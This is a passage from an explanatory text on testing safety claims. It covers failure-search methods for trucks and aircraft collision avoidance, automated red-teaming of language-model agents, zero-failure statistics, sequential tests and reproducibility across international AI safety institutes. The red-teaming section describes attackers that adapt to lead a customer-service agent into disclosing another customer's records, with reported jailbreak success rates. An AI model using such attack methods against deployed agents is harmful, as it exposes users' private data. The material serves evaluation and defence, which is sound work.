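The sixth run produced a counterexample. If the tester had picked speeds and loads at random, only about one run in 220 would have done so.

An engineer might have guessed that a fast, fully loaded truck would do worst, but the worst combination of thirty inputs, including every worker's position and the timing of every turn, is much harder to guess. The search also becomes harder, because the score can rise and fall irregularly as the inputs change. The program may stop at a point where every small change raises the score, even though a very different combination would score far lower. Restarting from several different points makes this less likely but doesn't rule it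 out.

### Random and guided search compared

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose the inputs. They gave the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and up to ten earlier attempts with their scores, and asked it for the next attempt. They compared its results with those published for other search programs on 21 requirements from an annual competition. One of those programs, FReaK, learns a simplified model of the system and then calculates which input should score lowest.

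Five of the requirements show how much the results vary. Each method had ten searches per requirement. The figures are the average number of simulations before a search found a counterexample, excluding searches that found none.

| Requirement concerns | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed | None found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| A line of cars following each other | 338.1 (7 of 10 searches) | 110.5 | 9.0 |
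| A car's gear changes | 932.0 (3 of 10 searches) | 2.4 | None found |
| A neural network used as a controller | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 of 10 searches) |
| A steam condenser | None found | 45.1 | None found |

The language model came first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a counterexample with its first simulation every time. A program that works only with numbers could hardly do this, because it has no information before the first score. The language model can infer from the words "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle is worth trying. (The competition's problems are public, so it may also have seen some of them in training.)

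But on the neural network controller, random sampling succeeded in every search, while the language model succeeded in only one of ten. This may be partly because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited their method to 100 simulations per search to save money, while the other methods had up to 1,500. A tester who can afford it should probably use more than one method, since one may easily falsify a requirement that another fails to falsify.

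### Looking for the most likely failure

The lowest score can come from an absurd situation, such as a worker diving under the truck from behind a shelf, where no braking system would help. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely failure instead of the worst one.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for failures in a system. At each step of a simulated run, the program chooses what happens in the surroundings, such as a turn by another vehicle, and receives a penalty that is larger for less probable choices. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the probability, so one manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds the same penalty as three with a probability of 1 in 10 each. If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a reward. Otherwise it receives a further penalty equal to the run's closest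 distance to a failure, which trains it to get closer in later runs. With practice, the program learns to cause failures through events that are as probable as possible.

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

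In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all of them to fly at the same vertical rate, so none gained separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures required a pilot to fly hard in the wrong direction before obeying, which pilots very rarely do.

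The 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because Lee and colleagues started the encounters from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then searched for ways to cause one. To estimate a real rate, the tester has to sample encounters as they occur in the sky, which is slow when failures are rare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that a reliable estimate of a one-in-a-billion event would take billions of simulations. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester makes dangerous encounters, say, 1,000 times more common in the simulator than in reality, then counts each as one thousandth of an encounter. However, it is hard to know in advance which encounters to make more common.

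Adaptive stress testing can also compare two systems by searching for cases where one fails and the other doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near collision and the older system, TCAS, did not. The opposite search found 39 runs in which only TCAS had one. The 28 runs would refute a claim that ACAS X is never worse than TCAS, but not the claim that it is safer overall, which rests on large random samples of encounters.

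All of these failures happened in a simulator with perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. A counterexample may therefore reveal a fault in the simulator rather than the system, and some real failures may depend on sensor errors that the simulator lacks. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to check and correct their simulations. The truck company could likewise repeat its worst simulated runs with a real truck and a dummy. If the truck stops 2.6 metres from the dummy where the simulator predicted 1.5, the company has to correct the simulator before anyone can draw conclusions about the claim.

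### Searching for failures in a language model

A tester can search for failures in the telephone company's customer-service agent in much the same way. The inputs are messages, and a failure is a conversation in which the agent discloses another customer's record. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes the attacks.

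Unlike with the truck, the tester can't measure the distance between a refusal and a disclosure in metres, so they have to invent a score. One option is to count the steps the agent completed, such as looking up the customer, opening the account and repeating a detail. The tester can confirm each step in the agent's logs. When the failure has no such steps, as with harmful advice, the tester usually needs a person or another model to rate each reply.

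These graders make mistakes, which matter more in a search than in a random sample. A grader might wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless replies in a random sample, but a search that keeps whatever scores well may select for those errors. For example, it might get the agent to make up an address, which a grader could mistake for a disclosure. So the tester should check successful attacks with a different grader from the one that guided the search.

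*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used different graders for training and evaluation. Training raised the attacking model's success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on unfamiliar goals. The smaller gain matters because new kinds of attack may be the ones a regulator most wants to find. For some of the unfamiliar goals, the success rate was zero because the procedure for preparing the attacks had changed the details of the goal, so a reader who saw only the success rate could wrongly conclude that the target was safe.

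Attackers also adapt. A fraudster who gets a refusal can change the story and try again. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), training raised one small attacking model's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 27.5% to 90% on a standard set of harmful requests, over conversations of several messages. In *Red-TTT* (2026), an attacker that kept learning during the attack did better than one that made the same number of attempts and kept the best. A good result against an attacker that never learns is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist attackers who adapt.

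Automated attackers can now outperform people on some tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. On a 2025 set of tests in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions, the model had a substantially higher average success rate than human red-teamers. It also succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, so a success rate means little unless readers know both the attacker and the version of the target. Human red-teamers are still worth keeping because they may think of kinds of attack that the model does not try.

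How likely a failure is depends on whether there is an attacker. With honest customers, the most likely failure is the most useful one to find, as it is for aircraft. But a fraudster will deliberately send a very unusual message if it works, and may then share it with others.

Even several disclosures found this way would not refute the company's claim of at most 1 disclosure in 10,000 conversations, because the tester searched for messages that cause disclosures. The tester can pass the attacks on to the engineers and ask for a new claim that covers deliberate attackers, such as "this attacker succeeds on at most 5 of 200 target accounts when allowed 100 messages about each".

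### When the search finds nothing

When a search by Lee and colleagues found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the program had missed one. No method can settle this in every case. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), a paper on automated driving, explains that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it meets its specification, so testers can't determine the true lowest score exactly.

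The steam condenser shows that an unsuccessful search can mislead. Ten random searches and ten searches by the language model found no counterexample, and a company that had run only those might have felt confident. FReaK found a counterexample in all ten of its searches, after about 45 simulations on average.

A search that finds no failures is still useful if readers can tell how hard the tester looked. The tester and the company should agree in advance on the number of runs or messages. Otherwise the company can stop as soon as the results look good, and a critic can always say that a longer search would have found something. Computing time is a fairer measure of effort when one method does much more work between runs than another, which is why Lee and colleagues used it.

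Testers should check the search on a planted fault, such as simulated brakes that respond a second late at certain speeds, just as they check a grader on conversations with known scores. If the search misses that fault in 1,500 runs, its failure to find anything wrong with the normal truck is very weak evidence that the truck has no faults.

Coverage measures show which conditions the search tested. The truck company could divide speed into four bands, load into five, lighting into three levels and floors into two kinds, which makes 120 combinations. If the search visited 35 of them, the report should list the other 85. Guided searches tend to leave many combinations untried because they concentrate on places where the score is already low. A tester with 1,500 runs might therefore use 1,000 for random sampling and 500 for a guided search. The random runs would cover more combinations and,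 unlike the guided runs, can support an estimate of the failure rate.

Coverage counts only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving test that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. The test could cover every weather condition and still miss a failure caused by that combination. They argue that a smaller set of tests, with a stated range of events and a record of every failure, can be more informative than a larger one that reports only the average success.

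For the truck, a useful report of an unsuccessful search might read: "In 1,000 random and 500 guided runs, covering 96 of 120 combinations of speed, load, lighting and floor, the lowest score was +0.3. The same guided search found a planted brake fault after 60 runs." The lowest score shows how much room for error was left. A truck that never came closer than 2.3 metres has passed, but a slightly worn brake could eliminate the 30-centimetre margin, so the company should test worn brakes next.

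## How much a passed test shows

Suppose the telephone company runs 1,000 randomly chosen test conversations and the agent discloses no records. An agent that disclosed a record in one conversation in 2,000 would produce the same result about 61% of the time, so the company can't report a failure rate of zero, only how high the true rate could be before such a result became unlikely.

### The limit from zero failures

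Call the failure rate *p*. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and if the conversations are independent, all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

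*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 250 clean trials, the number of reviewed renewals in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The company's limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956 clean conversations, or about 30,000. If the company wants to allow for one disclosure, the chance of seeing at most one has to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

This raises the number of conversations to about 47,000.

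Passing a test can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A model that complied with 1 in 100 such prompts on average would refuse all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that complied with 1 in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time. The 520 prompts are therefore what Mayo calls a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, but they barely test the claim that it is below 1 in 1,000.

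### When 30,000 conversations count for less

The formula assumes the conversations are independent, but the company would probably write 300 templates, such as a husband asking to update his wife's address, and generate 100 variations of each. An agent that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well, so 100 variations are less informative than 100 unrelated conversations.

The usual correction depends on the correlation between outcomes within a template, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* conversations per template and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of conversations is

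*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation is 0.1, the company's 30,000 conversations provide as much evidence as 30,000/10.9, or about 2,750, independent ones. By the rule above, a test with no failures supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 920 on the failure rate. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and prefers models that let the failure rate differ between templates. A standard model of that kind gives a limit of about 1 in 2,300, still well above 1 in 10,000.

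Generating more variations would barely help. According to the shortcut, 300 templates with this correlation can never be worth more than 3,000 independent conversations, however many variations the company runs. Adding templates would help much more, since 5,700 templates with ten variations each would be worth about 30,000 independent conversations. The company also has to estimate the correlation, which it can't do from a clean run because there are no failures. An older version that failed more often might provide a rough estimate.

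The company should also say what it is counting, such as prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that used 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a bad response. This supports an estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts produce a bad response. Users receive individual responses, though, and nobody can work out the share of those that are bad from the published figures.

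A company can also weaken its result by looking at the data before deciding when to stop. Suppose it plans to stop at 30,000 conversations if there are no disclosures, but to continue to 47,000 if there is one, 63,000 if there are two, and 78,000 if there are three. Each of these would be a valid 95% test if the company had chosen it in advance. Using all four gives an agent whose disclosure rate is exactly at the limit four chances to pass, so it passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

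Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect. If the company runs the 30,000-conversation test five times on fresh conversations and reports only the best run, an agent at the limit has a 23% chance of at least one clean run. The company can prevent this by registering every run with the regulator before it starts and reporting them all.

Finally, the grader may miss disclosures. If it catches only 80% of them, the company needs about 37,500 clean conversations instead of 30,000. The company can estimate the share the grader catches by planting disclosures, but by the same formula, a grader that catches all 50 planted disclosures could still be missing up to about 6% of disclosures.

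### Failures too rare to test for

Computers can run 30,000 conversations fairly quickly, but the same arithmetic makes testing infeasible for the failure rates that aviation requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running constantly.

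Engineers had hoped to avoid this by recording how a program's failure rate fell as they fixed each bug, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs much more slowly than a tester can run them. If a system receives one input a day in real use and a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. This helps the telephone company somewhat, since it can test far faster than requests arrive, but it doesn't help with a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second.

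*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

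A poster on the safety engineers' mailing list *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars each driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released its product. Waymo's crash record likewise comes largely from carrying the public. Such evidence can justify keeping a system in use or withdrawing it, but it arrives too late for the initial decision on whether to allow it.

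IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What earlier evidence can add

A regulator usually has some prior evidence about a system. The developer may have built similar systems before, or an earlier version may have worked well for years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much such evidence could help.

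They began with an observer who has no prior information. If software has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. If the same formula applies to conversations, an agent that has had 30,000 without a disclosure has a 30,000/80,000, or 37.5%, chance of getting through a year of 50,000 requests without one. This is consistent with the company's claim, which allows about five disclosures a year, but it may surprise a regulator who has just read that the test found none.

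In a simple version of their model, earlier evidence counts as extra clean conversations. If the regulator accepts that experience with version 3.0 is worth 20,000 of them, version 3.1 needs only 10,000 more. The 20,000 is hard to justify because nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a small change can introduce a new fault. When the required reliability is very high, almost all the confidence has to come from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should run for a million hours before its first failure, but which the developer can test for only 1,000, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

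A developer's good record gives limited assurance about its next product. If ten products built by the same method all met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will miss its target is 1/12, or about 8%, which is far too high for a flight computer. Mathematical proofs can help more, but they apply to a formal description of the system, and the description or the proof may be wrong. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement would not be dramatic.

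Earlier evidence can reasonably shorten a test of a modest claim, such as the telephone company's, but it can't replace the missing million years. The regulator should record how many conversations it credited to the earlier evidence, so that others can see how much of the conclusion came from the test.

### Ordinary users and attackers

A failure rate for ordinary customers is an average weighted by how often customers send each message. Suppose one odd sentence makes the agent disclose any record, and ordinary customers use it once in ten million conversations. The agent would almost certainly pass a test of 30,000 randomly chosen customer conversations, but a fraudster who discovered the sentence would succeed every time.

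Kaur makes the same point about any two groups of users. A clean result on one group places no limit on the failure rate for another unless the tester can justify an assumption that connects them. Levy and Perl (2026) accept this restriction in *Bounding the Black Box*, their proposal for certifying AI systems. Their method treats failures as random events, as aviation does, and they say a certificate would not cover deliberate attacks.

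Testing only with hostile messages has the opposite weakness. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them to use for comparison.

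An attacker's attempts are also hard to count. If an expert sends 100 messages, changing each one in response to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. An independent repetition would need a fresh start with a different person or random seed. Under the telephone company's proposed claim about attackers, an attacker may send 100 messages about each of 200 accounts. If the attacker starts afresh on each account, those 20,000 messages count as 200 independent trials, and if every attack fails, the limit is about 1.5% per account for that attacker. If the attacker carries lessons from one account to the next, all the messages together may count as only one trial.

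A few failed campaigns can still be strong evidence of safety if the attacker usually succeeds against unsafe systems and usually fails against safe ones. Suppose that, in trials on reference systems, a red team broke into 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then nine times as probable against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If the team had instead broken into 85% of safe systems, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as probable against a safe one. To interpret a failed campaign, the regulator therefore needs to know how often the attacker succeeds against acceptably safe systems as well as unsafe ones.

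Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a fraudster who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For tasks with several steps, the risk depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with four steps. The tester starts the agent ten times at each step, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the tester can have the same confidence in that limit for only 10 attempts.

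### Setting the pass mark

According to Levy and Perl, no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable failure rate as a number. They propose that an authority first decide on the rate and the conditions of use, which is a judgement about values, and that testers then measure whether the system meets that rate under those conditions.

The authority and the company also have to decide how many failures the test allows. A test that allows none needs the fewest conversations, 30,000, to support the company's claim, but many good agents would not pass it. An agent whose failure rate is exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each test in this table.

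| Disclosures allowed | Conversations | Chance that an agent at 1 in 20,000 passes | Chance that an agent at 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | Over 99% |

An agent twice as good as the claim requires would fail the cheapest test more than three quarters of the time. The company can pay for a longer test or build an agent that exceeds the claim by a much wider margin. The regulator has to consider the risk of wrongly failing an agent as well as wrongly passing one, since a wrong failure may keep a useful service from customers.

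Kaur suggests basing the standard of evidence on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, the regulator should approve only when the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, the test result must be at least 100 times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If a safe system fails in 1 of 20,000 conversations and an unsafe one in 1 of 10,000, a test that allows no failures needs 92,097 conversations to meet this standard. The safe system would pass that test only about 1% of the time, so it is better to allow some failures and count them.

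### Tests that can stop early

A test with a fixed length wastes effort when the answer is clear early. Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly and stop once there is enough evidence. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces them to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed them for quality control.

In the telephone company's test, the regulator wants to reject agents that disclose records in 1 conversation in 10,000 (the bad rate) and approve those that do so in 1 in 50,000 (the good rate). After each conversation, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the bad rate by their probability at the good rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each disclosure multiplies it by 5, because disclosures are five times as common at the bad rate, and each clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.99992. The agent passes if the ratio falls to 1/20, and the test ends without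 approval if the ratio reaches 20.

| Disclosures so far | The test ends without approval if the latest came within the first | Otherwise the agent passes on reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 37,400 conversations |
| 1 | – | 57,600 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 77,700 |
| 3 | 22,900 | 97,800 |
| 4 | 43,000 | 117,900 |

The tester may look at the results after every conversation because the two stopping points already account for repeated checks. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however often they count their money. Similarly, an agent at the bad rate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, and an agent at the good rate has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

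The test takes about 60,000 conversations on average for an agent at the good rate and about 40,000 for one at the bad rate. A fixed-length test with similar error rates would take about 92,000 for either. Tests tend to run longest for agents at about 1 in 20,000, which are hard to assign to either group, so the agreement should set a maximum length. An agent that fails the test may still meet the company's claim, because an agent at exactly 1 in 10,000 meets the claim but would usually fail.

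Savings can be larger when the tester needs only a rough score. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues found that they could score 206 models that handle images and text with 80% fewer resources if a margin of ±2.5 percentage points was acceptable. That margin would be far too wide for testing a limit of 1 in 10,000. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to test language models, likewise concludes that the savings from stopping early depend on how difficult the decision is.

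A sequential test can also help a developer decide whether testing is still revealing new problems. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure the tester has not yet seen. They tried their method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. When a trusted grader checked every session, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10%. When a cheaper, less reliable grader did most of the grading, the trusted grader checked only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 in total.

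The method treats all new kinds of failure alike, so a harmless formatting error counts as much as a deleted database. Li and colleagues point out that if a very rare failure could cause unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage.

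## Making a safety result repeatable by others

Drug regulators have traditionally wanted two trials of a new medicine. A regulator who receives a clean result from the telephone company's 30,000 conversations may likewise want a second team to test the agent. If the second team gets a different result, the agent may have changed, one team may have made a mistake, or the teams may have measured different things.

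In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore, government bodies that test AI models, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The American and British margins of error were only about half a point, so chance was unlikely to explain the gap. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text it let the model write. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

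Singapore's first result was probably repeatable, since the same software would have kept mishandling the same kinds of answer. It failed only when other teams used their own software. In a safety test, a fault like this could hide a danger. If the telephone company's software cut off every reply after 100 words, the grader would never see a disclosure that came later in the reply. The company could repeat its clean result every week, and a contractor using the same software could reproduce it. Only a team with its own software would be likely to find the disclosures.

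### Why two teams get different numbers

The simplest reason a repeated test can give a different result is chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

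In several set-ups the standard deviation was 1.5 points or more. At 1.5 points, two laboratories that each run the test once will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20, even if they follow the same procedure. If each averages ten runs, a difference of more than 1.3 points is equally rare.

Refusals vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply with the same prompt flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them.

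Runs of the same test can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, because rounding can change which token that is. The effect of rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the answer to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The chips that run AI models do many additions, in an order that depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they process together. A tester's result can therefore depend on how busy the provider's computers are.

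Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how changing the chip or batch size can change a model's answer. At one point in a reply, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the replies differed by a word, they could diverge further. The team tested four small models on 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on a short set of competition maths problems, but only about 1 point on a larger set. When the computers stored numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16, the variation almost disappeared.

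Engineers can also fix the order of the additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this on one type of chip but slows the main calculations by about 20%. It also proposes a method that gives identical results on different types of chip. Exact replays are useful when a company and a tester disagree about a single counterexample. They do little to improve an estimate of a failure rate, because an identical conversation adds no new information.

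The configuration of the computers that run a test can also affect its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that it can move agents' scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for such agents, has since recalibrated the time, processing power and memory that its tasks allow. An agent that runs out of memory in a test of hacking ability might succeed on an attacker's computer with more memory.

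Prompts can have a larger effect. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, Llama 3.1 scored 73.3 when the British institute tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the prompts. None of these scores is wrong. A test for a dangerous capability should probably use the best prompts the tester can find, since an attacker would, while a test of everyday service should use prompts like the ones ordinary customers write.

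The number of attempts also changes what a score means. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% can't be calculated from the single-attempt score. If the agent had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The at-least-once figure is more relevant for a dangerous capability, because a criminal can try again. For a safeguard, the regulator needs to know the share of cases in which it works on every attempt.

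Graders may be the most worrying source of disagreement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people and two AI judges scored the same agents. One judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when agents started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it.

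Finally, the two teams may not have tested the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services through which providers offer models. Over more than four months, the checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. All but three changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked two providers about the changes, both declined to give details, and one said it makes changes regularly.

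### Three joint exercises

The test of Llama 3.1 was the first of three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. The network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues report the third.

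| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on maths and reading, plus an American test in 14 languages |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain led, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
| Third, July 2025 | The same nine members, led by Singapore on fraud and data leaks and by Britain on cybersecurity | Two models as agents in nine languages, with two more as judges, and another two on hacking tasks |

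The nine languages in the third exercise were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each language. Model A behaved safely on about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on 14% to 35%. These figures come from a single run for each model and language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

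The Farsi results show that a model can look safe because it is unable to complete a harmful task. In the tasks that could leak sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the models often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly finished them in Farsi, because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A second laboratory with better-translated tools might get a worse safety result from the same models.

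In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started from a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. For example, doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on one set of tasks by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. The report's closing recommendations swap the two models by mistake, but readers can catch the error because the report also includes the detailed results. Results from two models aren't enough to predict which settings will matter for a third, but a regulator could use the same method to find out.

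The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A company could mistake failures like these for evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

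The network changed its methods from one exercise to the next. After the first, the institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. In the third, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' scores from the human graders. They also rewrote the judges' instructions to define passes as well as failures.

In July 2026 the network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to run several trials of each question, keep full logs of both the model and the judge, and refine their prompts on questions that don't count towards the final score. The guidance mostly covers automated tests of what models can do, and leaves out red-teaming and most problems specific to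 agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### What a repeatable report contains

The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write reports and outsiders can use it to judge them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from before the standard existed.

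*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes a "claim inventory" for all kinds of safety claims. For each claim, researchers would state its scope, the materials needed to check it, who may see those materials, and what remains uncertain. The scope includes whether they tested the product that customers use or a special version, such as one with its refusals weakened to reveal what the model can do.

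Combining these proposals with the network's guidance, the telephone company's report should contain at least:

- each claim, with its limit and refuting observation;
- the versions of the model, filter and permission check, the provider, and settings such as temperature;
- whether the test used the live service or a copy, and the version of the test software;
- the test conversations, or an account of how the testers wrote and checked them;
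- the number of attempts, and how the testers combined them into a score;
- the grader's instructions, and how often it agreed with people;
- complete logs, including those of runs that the testers discarded;
- confidence limits, known weaknesses, and any ties between the testers and the company.

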